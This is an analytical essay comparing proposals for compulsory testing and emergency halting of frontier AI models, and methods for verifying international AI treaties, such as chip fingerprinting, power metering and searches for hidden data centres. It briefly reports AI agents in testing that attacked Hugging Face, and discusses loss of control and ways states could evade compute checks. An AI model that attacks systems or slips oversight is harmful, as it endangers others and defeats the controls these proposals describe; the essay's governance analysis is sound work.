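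### Amodei's aviation model

On 10 June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for compulsory testing of frontier models. He compared them with cars, aircraft and drugs, and took the FAA as his main example. A qualified outside body would test each model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Amodei thought AI might later resemble weapons-grade nuclear material and need stricter rules, but that it was too early to write them.

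Anthropic (2026) published the details the same day as its Advanced AI Framework. The rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Each would hire at least one independent evaluator, who would see the full risk reports and publish a review of them. The agency could fine a developer, bar it from deploying more models until it corrected a violation, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use.

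The framework is more cautious about refusal than the essay. Its options for legislators include requiring the agency to go to court for any remedy and barring it from acting on its own view of the risk. Under both rules, the agency could seek to stop a model only if the required reports were missing, the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or the reports found a significant risk of catastrophe. The evaluator's opinion would then often decide the matter. Anthropic acknowledges that companies might shop for a lenient evaluator and suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best at random, much as Gujarat did with its pollution auditors.

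Aviation also shows why it can be risky to let a company check its own products. The FAA had delegated much of the checking of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing employees. Boeing's analysis assumed that pilots would recognise a fault in a new flight-control system and respond within seconds. One plane crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total.

### OpenAI's evaluation without a veto

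OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) assigns testing to the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Once CAISI had enough staff and equipment, the most capable models would need its evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. The company would make the decision and have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. Outside assessors certified by CAISI would also periodically review each large developer, including its progress towards recursive self-improvement.

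Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed the blueprint line by line in a commentary with the same title, Khan (2026), *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. She concludes that an evaluator who cannot withhold permission is not really a gate. Public findings and later lawsuits may discipline a company in ordinary cases, but neither can undo a catastrophe. The deadline makes this worse because a model is permitted automatically if CAISI misses it, so the rule is weakest when CAISI is busiest. If CAISI could evaluate 12 models a year and companies submitted 20, eight would be released unexamined. Khan suggests that a missed deadline should trigger a limited extension instead.

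She also objects to the timing of OpenAI's proposal to replace state laws with federal law on the same risks, because the methods for measuring self-improvement or loss of control do not exist yet. If Congress cancelled the state laws first, developers could spend years under neither state laws nor workable federal ones. She questions whether private assessors are needed at all. Because there are roughly five frontier laboratories, the government could do the assessments itself, perhaps sooner and with fewer conflicts of interest.

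A reasonable argument for OpenAI's design is that it keeps a single official from deciding which models the public may use. An administration that can block a model for safety can also block one for political reasons. Anthropic addresses the same worry by keeping the veto but limiting it with court review and a closed list of risks.

### The Obernolte–Trahan bill

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of a Great American AI Act on 4 June. On 23 July they introduced the draft's rules for frontier models as a separate bill, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee.

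The bill's strictest duties apply to "very large" developers, those that in the past three years had revenues above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

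The Secretary could then order the company to stop developing, releasing or internally using the model. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. The order would also cover modified copies of the model and, in most cases, new models trained largely on its outputs. These emergency orders would be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

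The bill does not require a licence for models, so a company could release one without prior approval. The standard it sets for the verifier also differs from the NRC's. A developer must reduce catastrophic risk until the model's expected benefits outweigh it, so a sufficiently useful model could pass with a considerable chance of disaster. The NRC sets a fixed goal for the risk to people living near a reactor, however cheap its electricity is.

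The bill would also become less effective over time. It sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute and lets officials raise that threshold but not lower it, even though the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling.

### ARI's government examiners

ARI would start with government examiners instead of private ones, because it sees no healthy market of verifiers yet. Some examiners would test the models, while others would continuously examine the company's practices, as the Federal Reserve's teams do at the largest banks. They would assess whether a developer follows its safety framework and whether the framework is good enough. Private verifiers might later take over much of the first task, with fees paid through a government fund, but the government would always decide the second.

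Developers would also file confidential reports on how far they had automated their own research. ARI bases this proposal on corporate financial reporting, with a report every quarter and another within four business days of any major change. The reports would include the share of compute that AI systems use for research without human direction and the share of those systems' work that people check. Auditors can verify these numbers more easily than a company's estimate of how much faster it is working. A quarter is a long time in this field, so the four-day rule may prove more useful than the quarterly reports.

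In an emergency, senior officials could immediately halt development, internal use or release. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

| Proposal | Who tests | Who can refuse or stop a model | Does it cover internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Anthropic | Independent evaluators or a government agency | An agency, possibly only through a court | In risk reports, for models much riskier than the public ones |
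| OpenAI | CAISI before release; certified assessors periodically | Only the developer | In the periodic assessments |
| FRONTIER Act | A licensed verifier that the developer hires | The Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency | Yes |
| ARI | Government examiners, later with private verifiers | Senior officials in an emergency, then a court | Yes |

None of the four requires explicit approval before every release, whereas the NRC must approve a reactor before it starts. Khanna's bill, with its licensing agency, comes closer.

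### Newcomers and incumbents

Licensing may protect large companies from competition, because they can afford lawyers, auditors and months of delay more easily than small ones. The usual answer is to exempt small developers. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, gave this answer in the sponsors' announcement (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Khan replies that a start-up would still face the full cost when it tried to join the leaders.

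Exemptions based on money also leave a gap. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours on H100s, or about $170 million at an assumed rent of $2.50 an hour. A company could train such a model and stay far below the bill's $10 billion threshold for outside verification, and even below the $1 billion threshold for publishing a safety framework. Its model might be as dangerous as a large company's. Public funding for testing would help more than an exemption, because it would reduce costs for newcomers while holding them to the same standard.

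### Certificates as liability shields

A company may use its certificate in court to show that it was careful. American law can give makers of high-risk medical devices stronger protection. The Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that federal approval of such a device blocks many state-law suits over its safety, so injured patients may have no claim even if the regulator made a mistake.

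Anthropic and ARI both say that compliance should give developers no immunity. OpenAI opposes "blanket safe harbors", but Khan finds this position too vague to apply because it does not settle what standard of care a court should use. The FRONTIER Act leaves in place state laws that don't single out AI developers, so many suits against developers would probably survive. But it protects the verifiers from almost all claims over a catastrophe. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and a verifier that had followed the rules could not be liable at all.

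There is a case for some protection, because a verifier with a few dozen employees could not pay for a disaster that cost billions, and without immunity or insurance there might be nobody willing to take the job. The bill also lets the government revoke the licence of a verifier that approved an unsafe model. ARI would allow limited protection while government examiners do the same checks, then withdraw it as the private verifiers' work becomes the main safeguard. ARI's arrangement is better because immunity does the least harm when somebody else is also checking.

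### What American courts might strike down

A rule that requires permission before publication is a prior restraint, which American courts rarely allow. Its relevance to AI depends on whether a model counts as speech. Mark and Scher start from a 1990s case about Snuffle, an encryption program whose author needed a government licence to publish it. The courts treated the source code, which people read, as protected expression, but not the object code, which only instructs a machine. The government gave up the case before it reached the Supreme Court, so the question is still open.

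Mark and Scher think model weights resemble object code and are probably not protected as speech, whereas training algorithms probably are, since engineers read and discuss them. They expect a licensing rule for releases to survive in court if it has clear criteria and fair procedures. A rule that made AI research secret would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable danger.

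They see administrative law as the larger obstacle to licensing. Courts now expect Congress to clearly authorise decisions of great economic importance, so an agency could not base a licensing system on an old statute. A new statute would solve that problem, but rule-making would still be slow. The FRONTIER Act gives officials 180 days to write their first rules, after which they must license verifiers. Companies then have up to a year to hire one. The first compulsory assessment might come eighteen months after the bill became law. If METR's recent trend continued, AI time horizons would double five times in that period.

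State laws could regulate developers during the wait, but the bill would bar states from adding new duties for developers on transparency, audits or incident reports. The June draft limited such a bar to three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but the July text has no end date. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that a weak federal law should not displace state laws at all.

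### Models in use before release

Requiring approval before release made sense for drugs and aircraft, which do little harm to the public before they are sold. An AI model can do harm earlier, during testing and internal deployment. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so a release test would have come too late to prevent the attack. A laboratory that used its best model only internally would never have to submit it for a release test.

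The FRONTIER Act and ARI's plan both cover internal use, but mainly through periodic examination and emergency orders. A regulator that wanted to require permission earlier would have to decide when, and there is no model to test before training begins. Reactor licensing suggests a way to handle this. After construction, the operator loads fuel and tests the reactor at low power, and may run it at full power only if the tests succeed.

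An AI regulator could divide permission in a similar way. The developer would first get approval for its security and training plan, then test the model on computers with no outside connection, then let a small group of staff use it with limited permissions. The developer's agents could run experiments freely across the company only after these stages. Each stage would supply evidence for the next. Most of the burden would come at the step to full internal use, where Amodei wants a wait of 60 to 90 days and a laboratory racing its rivals has most to lose from delay.

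## Checking compliance between rival states

A regulator can order a laboratory in its own country to admit inspectors and can punish it for refusing, but it has no such power abroad. If the United States and China agreed to slow their laboratories, each would want evidence that the other had done so. Arms-control specialists call gathering this evidence verification. It is useful only if it can convince a government that suspects the other side of lying.

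*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four questions. Did a state's declared computing happen as described? Did it obey the rules? Did the declared data centres also do undeclared work? Does the state have undeclared data centres? A state needs only one gap to cheat, so the chance of catching it is roughly the chance of detection at the weakest of these four points. In nuclear safeguards, the weakest point was detecting undeclared sites, as Iraq showed.

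### Tracing a chip back to a training run

Much of the later work builds on *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposes a way for inspectors to tell from a chip whether it had taken part in a forbidden training run. The chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it, would pause the chip at random moments and copy the part of the model's weights in its memory. The operator would store the copy, and the firmware would record only a hash, a short fingerprint from which nobody can reconstruct the weights.

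At an inspection, the operator must provide the copy of the weights that matches the fingerprint, along with a transcript of its training that includes the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors then test whether that training would have produced those weights. Faking a training history that ends in exactly the same weights should be very hard, though Shavit left the proof as an open problem.

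Inspectors can detect a forbidden run by finding just one of the chips it used. Shavit assumed ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP completed in a month would use about 1,300 of them, or one in 7,800. Inspectors would have to check about 19,000 chips a month, or 232,000 a year, for a 90% chance of finding at least one with an incriminating fingerprint. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, the work would require 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the IAEA had at the time.

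Banning smaller training runs would require more inspections. To catch runs of 10²⁴ FLOP on the same assumptions, the agency would have to check 2.3 million chips a year and would need about 2,300 inspectors, more than eight times as many as the IAEA has now. Inspectors could also sample only the chips they knew about. Shavit acknowledged that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to find them all.

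### The layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers, so that a state that defeats one must still defeat the others. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. The table also lists the methods for finding and visiting data centres.

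| Check | What it can catch | What the other side may learn | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and sales records | Chips missing from declared sites | Who owns how many chips | Companies have records; no international register |
| Satellite images and power data | Large undeclared data centres | Location and rough size | In use |
| Inspectors in declared data centres | Missing chips, altered wiring | Layout and equipment, perhaps more | Routine in nuclear plants; an idea for AI treaties |
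| Checks built into chips | Undeclared or falsified work | Little if the chip is secure, a great deal if not | Some features on sale; not secure against a state |
| Network taps | Traffic that does not fit the declared work | Data passing between chips, unless a sealed device analyses it | Mostly an idea |
| Power sensors and re-run samples | False logs, unexplained computing | Code, data and weights, unless a sealed cluster analyses them | Research methods; no complete system |
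| Challenge inspections | A suspected hidden site | Whatever is in the building | In force for chemical weapons, never used; an idea for AI |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any violation that people know about | Whatever the witness knows | Usable now; effectiveness unknown |
| Intelligence | Any violation | Secrets taken without consent | In use |

Checks built into the chip could reveal the most, because the chip handles all the work. Many chips already have secure boot, which lets them start only with approved software, and some have Confidential Computing, which encrypts data so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. Companies designed these features mainly to keep out hackers, but under a treaty the party being checked owns the chip and can take it apart in a laboratory. The chip's designer may also be a company from the rival state. China would have to trust that an American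 firm had not built in a back door, and the United States would have to trust Chinese firms in the same way.

A network tap would record the data that chips exchange and compare them with the declared work. It is a separate device that both sides could examine before installing it. Operators could add some versions to existing data centres, but the strongest versions would need new hardware next to each chip.

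The third technical layer combines sensors with re-running. The operator logs the work, and inspectors repeat small pieces of it to check that the results match. If the operator has falsified 1% of the segments in a log, re-running 300 segments at random gives a 95% chance of catching at least one falsified segment. In a log of 10,000 segments, that takes only 3% of the original compute. But large training runs don't repeat exactly, because of small differences in how the hardware does its arithmetic. Inspectors therefore have to accept a near match, and an operator may be able to hide a change within the tolerance.

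Re-running declared work can show that it happened, but not that the site did nothing else. Power meters can help detect undeclared work. Suppose a site with 30,000 chips draws 30 megawatts, and inspectors can predict the power its declared work needs to within 10%. Undeclared work using up to 3 megawatts could then go unnoticed. That is enough power for about 3,000 chips, which could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in ten days. Measurement error at large reprocessing plants can hide diverted plutonium in the same way.

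Baker and colleagues suggest that both states protect their secrets by building a small cluster and guarding it together. Code, data and weights could be loaded into the cluster, but it would output only a verdict such as "complies" or "does not comply", so neither side would have to hand its model to the other. But the two states would have to agree on every component of the cluster, and a spy who got into it would find some of the most valuable files in both countries.

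The layers of verification that rely on people, such as whistleblowing, need no new technology. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A government running a secret AI project would choose loyal staff and watch them closely, so nobody can predict how likely they would be to report it. Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

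### Finding undeclared data centres

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for AI agreements and finds that they focus more on chips that inspectors already monitor than on finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to become impossible first as the relevant clusters shrink.

Smaller sites are harder to detect mainly because their cooling equipment is less conspicuous. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling towers or chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital, hotel or supermarket. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units. Electricity records are also little help in finding a cluster that small, because millions of customers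 draw 100 kilowatts.

The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single program that classifies satellite images. In its test sample, the program recognised all the data centres above 10 megawatts and missed the four smaller ones. Epoch AI's analysts find sites harder to locate below about 100 megawatts. The 10-megawatt figure is probably optimistic for a search of all of China or the United States, because finding a data centre is harder than recognising one in a picture. Intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers, but a state may also hide its site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a concealed cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the upper end would be difficult to hide.

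A state could hide a data centre in a building that already uses a lot of power, such as an aluminium smelter. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, suggests that inspectors visit every smelter to check that nobody has converted it.

### MIRI's draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that other states could join, and includes a full draft treaty with commentary. A technical body would run the inspections, and the two governments would each check the body's findings with their own intelligence services.

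| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Only with approved methods and the consent of American and Chinese inspectors |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place or network | Only at declared and monitored sites |

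The upper limit is below the amount of compute that laboratories have already used to train models. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by the middle of 2025. People could keep using these models but could not improve them much. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can predict the scale at which a model becomes dangerous, and because better algorithms will make a training run of the same size produce a more capable model.

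The monitoring limit of 10²² FLOP is very low. A run that size takes about 7,000 chip-hours at 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, which costs roughly $17,000 at $2.50 per chip-hour. Any larger run would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site. An earlier version of the treaty, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, treated 30 days of silence from the agency as approval. The newer rule prevents a busy agency from letting a run through unexamined, but it would also let either government block a foreign university's project by not sending an inspector.

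Each state would have 120 days to find all its chip clusters above the 16-chip limit, move them to declared sites and register them. It would then update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working ones until officials had watched them being destroyed. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Inspectors would at first work at the sites, where they would use cameras, take power and network measurements, and re-run samples of the chips' work. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

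The draft allows lighter checks at sensitive sites, such as the data centres of armed forces and intelligence agencies. States would be unlikely to sign without such an exception, but a government that wanted to cheat would do it at those sites.

The treaty would restrict research on better methods for training general models, on training spread across many small sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Each state would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish violations. The treaty's technical body could interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

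Challenge inspections are visits at short notice to sites a state has not declared. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials could watch the building and search vehicles leaving it. A country would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year. If intelligence agencies suspected 1,000 buildings, 20 visits chosen at random would have a 2% chance of including any particular one, so finding a hidden site would depend almost entirely on good tips.

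The host might erase a model within that day, and erased weights leave no trace like the uranium dust that nuclear inspectors look for. Smuggling 1,000 chips past people searching the vehicles would be much harder. The 16-chip limit helps here because inspectors would only have to find the chips, without establishing what they had been used for.

The newer draft has a serious flaw: these visits need the consensus of an executive council whose first two members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself. The If Anyone Builds It version required only a majority of a 15-member council. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which MIRI cites as its model, gives the inspected state no right of refusal, and its council can stop an inspection only by a three-quarters vote. A two-member council can decide faster and may suit the two powers better, but it would leave each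 relying on its own spies in the most important case, when it suspects the other of a violation.

### The nuclear precedents

The commentary cites a precedent for almost every article. For the limits on training, it cites the 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests. In the 1991 START I treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange the locations of their strategic weapons. American and Russian inspectors carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years after the treaty took effect in 1994. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but could not easily sign a treaty alongside China. As a precedent, MIRI cites the inspection of Taiwan's nuclear sites. Taiwan is outside the NPT but lets the IAEA inspect them under an agreement that also involves the United States.

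These examples show that rival governments have accepted intrusive checks, but most covered far fewer objects than AI safeguards would. START I limited each side to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers, whereas the largest chip designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025. The most useful precedent may be START I's rule on missile tests, which required each side to give the other nearly all the measurements its missiles transmitted in flight, along with the equipment needed to read them. Inspectors of a training run would likewise need records of how a secret system performed, but a competitor would gain more from copying a training method than from a recording of a missile test.

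### Sixteen chips and a thousand

MIRI's limit of 16 chips is meant to make a forbidden run on unmonitored hardware impractically slow. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second per chip, 16 chips perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so they would need 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about five years, to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues assume the chips use faster, less precise arithmetic and run at half their top speed for it, which gives two years.

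| Hidden chips | Power | 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP on MIRI's assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 kW | 6 months | 5 years | 2 years |
| 100 | 100 kW | 29 days | 9.5 months | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 1.2 days |

The limit works as MIRI intends for a model trained from scratch, but less well for further training of an existing model, which is banned from 10²³ FLOP. Sixteen chips that nobody has to declare could reach that threshold in six months, or in 73 days on MIRI's assumptions. Anyone who had kept a copy of a strong open-weight model could train it further this way.

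A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips is the bigger problem. It would cost about $31 million at MIRI's prices, look like a supermarket from the air, and reach the main limit in a month. The IAEA also aims to detect the loss of one bomb's worth of plutonium within a month, but its inspectors know which storage site to visit and what it should contain. To match that goal, the AI agency would have to find an unknown building within a month of someone switching on the chips.

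MIRI's timetable has a gap of the same size. In its appendix, MIRI expects authorities to register clusters of more than 1,000 chips by the tenth day and those of more than 100 by the hundredth. A cluster of 900 chips could complete three forbidden runs before the second deadline. The appendix also allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100 chips, although the treaty itself gives states 120 days.

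A model trained with just over 10²⁴ FLOP, however, might be weaker than models anyone can already download, so passing that limit is not like finishing a bomb. If a dangerous model took 10²⁶ FLOP, 1,000 chips would need eight years to train it. A cheater who wanted to finish quickly would need 100,000 chips, which draw about 100 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten list three proposals with higher limits, one at 10²⁵ FLOP and two at 10²⁷, one of which is Aguirre's. A higher limit is much easier to check but leaves less margin if the estimate of the danger is wrong, and that margin shrinks as algorithms improve.

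### Smuggled chips and rented ones

New chips are the easy part of the inventory because few factories make them. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the draft, Scher (2025) guesses that about three plants make nearly all the main processors. Inspectors could record each chip's serial number at the plant and track the chip to a declared site.

Existing chips are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, but about a million might remain unaccounted for. MIRI estimates that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, which would be enough for 660 hidden clusters of 1,000 each.

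Comparing factory records with a national register would show which chips were missing, but many would be missing for innocent reasons. If owners had thrown away 3% of 20 million chips before the treaty, 600,000 would be missing even if nobody had cheated. A Chinese company that declared smuggled chips would also be admitting that somebody had broken American export law. An amnesty would probably bring in more chips than a threat. MIRI suggests that governments buy chips or subsidise electricity for owners who move them to monitored sites.

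Even a perfect register of chips is not enough, because laboratories can use chips remotely. Chinese laboratories have used Nvidia chips in foreign data centres without importing them. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. A register cannot show a violation of this rule, because the chip is where its owner says it is. The evidence is in the data centre's customer accounts, which may not name the laboratory if it rents through a company registered in a third country.

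A customer can also split a run among providers, training for a week in one data centre, then saving the weights and continuing in another, so that no provider sees a run above the limit. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours and costs about $1.7 million at the same assumed rent. To detect a split run, inspectors would have to combine customer records from many companies and countries, or examine the training at each site. MIRI's treaty would take the second approach, monitoring every large cluster in a member state regardless of who rented it.

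### Telling training from ordinary use

Governments would want data centres to keep serving customers under a treaty, so inspectors would have to distinguish this work from training. The two differ most in how much the chips communicate. In pre-training, groups of chips process different pieces of text and then exchange their updates to the weights, usually after every step. Groups that answer customers' questions have little data to exchange.

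Scher describes how inspectors could use this difference by putting slow connections between groups of chips. An update to a model with 200 billion weights is about 400 gigabytes. Sending it takes about two minutes at 25 gigabits per second, the speed above which MIRI's draft counts separate machines as one cluster. An ordinary training step takes seconds, so the run would become far slower.

But if developers could train well while exchanging updates only every 500 steps, the same link would add just a quarter of a second per step. The draft would therefore ban research on decentralised training. Reinforcement learning is hard to identify even without such advances, because on a network sensor a model generating attempts at a task looks like one serving customers. Shavit noted that the same chips also run scientific work such as climate models, and that inspectors have no simple way to tell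 from outside whether a job trains a neural network.

### Why a ban on self-improvement is harder to check

Inspectors can check a cap on compute by estimating the amount used from chips, hours and power. But a ban on self-improvement restricts what the computing is for, and they can determine that only by examining the content of the work.

The research itself often needs little hardware. Scher cites a study which found that about half of the algorithmic innovations in two frontier models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, had needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10²¹ FLOP, to develop. Eight H100s fit in one server and could do that much computing in four days. MIRI's draft would let anybody keep two such servers undeclared.

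Inspectors have a second chance to detect secret research, because researchers eventually need a bigger cluster to test their ideas. Inspectors could review the code of every large declared run for unapproved methods, which would expose a secret team that tried to use its discovery on a monitored cluster. The check fails if the team has a large enough cluster of its own.

Scher lists 28 ways to check a research ban, including interviews, sting operations, AI review of a company's code, and signed statements from employees in different departments. Some would work quite well as long as humans did the research. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and a ban would persuade most of them to do something else. Scher guesses that research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative.

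AI systems that can do research could make secret projects harder to detect. A secret project once needed both experts and chips, but it may soon need only chips, which would leave fewer people who might report it. Suppose each person on a project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With 500 people, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 99%. With 20 people and a few thousand AI agents, the chance is 18%.

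Governments could try to check what the agents do by using classifiers to scan all the requests and answers that pass through a data centre and flag AI research, much as companies already look for attempts to build weapons. They might also require chips to run only models from an approved list. Both methods need near-complete coverage, since agents can work on few chips and users can disguise their requests. Both also reveal more than a count of chips does. A state would have to let a system trusted by its rival scan its companies' AI traffic, and the same system could also be used for political surveillance.

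MIRI's draft treaty is meant to avoid most of this by stopping AI development early. Scher and colleagues wrote that running the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem to advance progress toward superintelligence much, so inspectors could concentrate on training. By August 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once models can automate much of AI research, a treaty has to control their use as well as their training, which requires more invasive measures.

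A waiting period like Amodei's would be no easier to check between states, because an evaluator needs a laboratory's internal logs to confirm compliance. A Chinese inspector with access to Anthropic's logs would see the methods that Chinese laboratories most want to copy, and an American inspector in a Chinese laboratory would pose the same threat. An automated reviewer in a jointly guarded cluster might help, but both sides would have to trust it to identify which experiments count as safety work.

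### How long it would take to get ready

Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence gathering could start almost at once, but the technical layers will take longer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals depend on tools that do not yet exist at the standard governments would need, including meters on chips, cryptographic proof that a training run obeyed the rules, and ways to check compliance without exposing secrets. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to each technical obstacle they identified, but expect that cheats could get around the chip-based and network-based layers until engineers have built real versions and tried to break them.

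Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that chips able to withstand secret cheating by a capable state would take two to five years to develop, though weaker versions could be ready in months. They had seen no significant progress by late 2025, so they thought the work had barely begun. Replacing the world's chips with secure ones might take another four years. MIRI hopes that adding devices to existing chips would take only one or two years, provided that inspectors already know where the chips are. Counting from late 2025, secure checks would be widespread between about 2028 and 2034.

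A treaty signed before then would depend on inspectors who work at the data centres. They could verify a complete shutdown with today's equipment, because a power meter and a camera are enough to show that a hall full of chips is off. Proving that running chips do nothing but serve customers still needs years of engineering.

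## What would make states agree, and how violations would be handled

Better monitoring tools would make compliance with an AI treaty easier to check, but would not give any government a reason to sign one. Nuclear safeguards rest on a political bargain. The first attempt at such a bargain failed within a year, and the one that succeeded came into force 25 years after Hiroshima.

### The Baruch Plan

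In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, about nine of them by the middle of the year. A group led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international authority, which would control the uranium mines and run the enrichment plants. The group doubted that inspectors could police plants run by national governments. If the authority alone were allowed to enrich uranium, checking for violations would be much simpler, because any national enrichment plant would be a violation whatever its purpose.

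Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations in June, added that no state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The United States would give up its bombs in stages, once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states ban and destroy the weapons first and settle the controls afterwards.

Baruch's sequence would have required the Soviet Union to admit foreigners and stop its own programme while the Americans still had bombs, and Gromyko's would have required the Americans to disarm with no way to see what Stalin was doing. Neither government would risk going first. The first Soviet reactor started up on 25 December 1946. Five days later the UN's atomic commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but a Soviet veto in the Security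 Council made the vote useless. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

An AI agreement would face the same problem. China would have to declare its chips and open its laboratories while American companies still had the stronger models. If both countries stopped first and worked out the checks later, each would have to trust the other for years.

Negotiators have since learned to trade concessions in smaller steps. Under an interim deal in November 2013, Iran diluted or converted its most highly enriched uranium over six months and received $4.2 billion of its frozen money in instalments. Either side could have stopped after any instalment without losing much. The United States and China could start similarly, for instance by each opening one data centre to inspection.

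### The bargain behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty

By 1964 five countries had tested nuclear weapons, and President Kennedy had warned that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s. In 1958 Ireland had proposed a treaty against the spread of the bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union eventually took up the idea because each wanted to keep the bomb from other countries, and the Soviet Union especially wanted to keep it from West Germany. The treaty let both superpowers keep their arsenals, so they no longer had to settle who would disarm first.

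States without nuclear weapons wanted something in return for agreeing not to build them. Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and promises them help with it. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but sets no deadline. Many governments also signed because they feared their neighbours' bombs more than they wanted their own, or because a nuclear-armed ally protected them. That ally could also apply pressure, as the United States did in the 1970s to stop weapons work in South Korea and Taiwan.

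Nuclear safeguards also needed industry's support. West German and Japanese companies worried that inspectors would disrupt their plants and leak their secrets to American competitors, whose own plants would be exempt. In 1967 President Johnson offered to accept safeguards on American civilian plants too. The negotiators who wrote the standard safeguards agreement also limited routine inspections to agreed points, partly to protect commercial secrets, and Iraq later took advantage of that limit.

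| Step | Year | Years after Hiroshima |
|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | 1946 | 1 |
| IAEA opens | 1957 | 12 |
| Ireland proposes a treaty | 1958 | 13 |
| States begin signing the NPT | 1968 | 23 |
| NPT enters into force | 1970 | 25 |
| China and France join | 1992 | 47 |
| IAEA board approves the Additional Protocol | 1997 | 52 |

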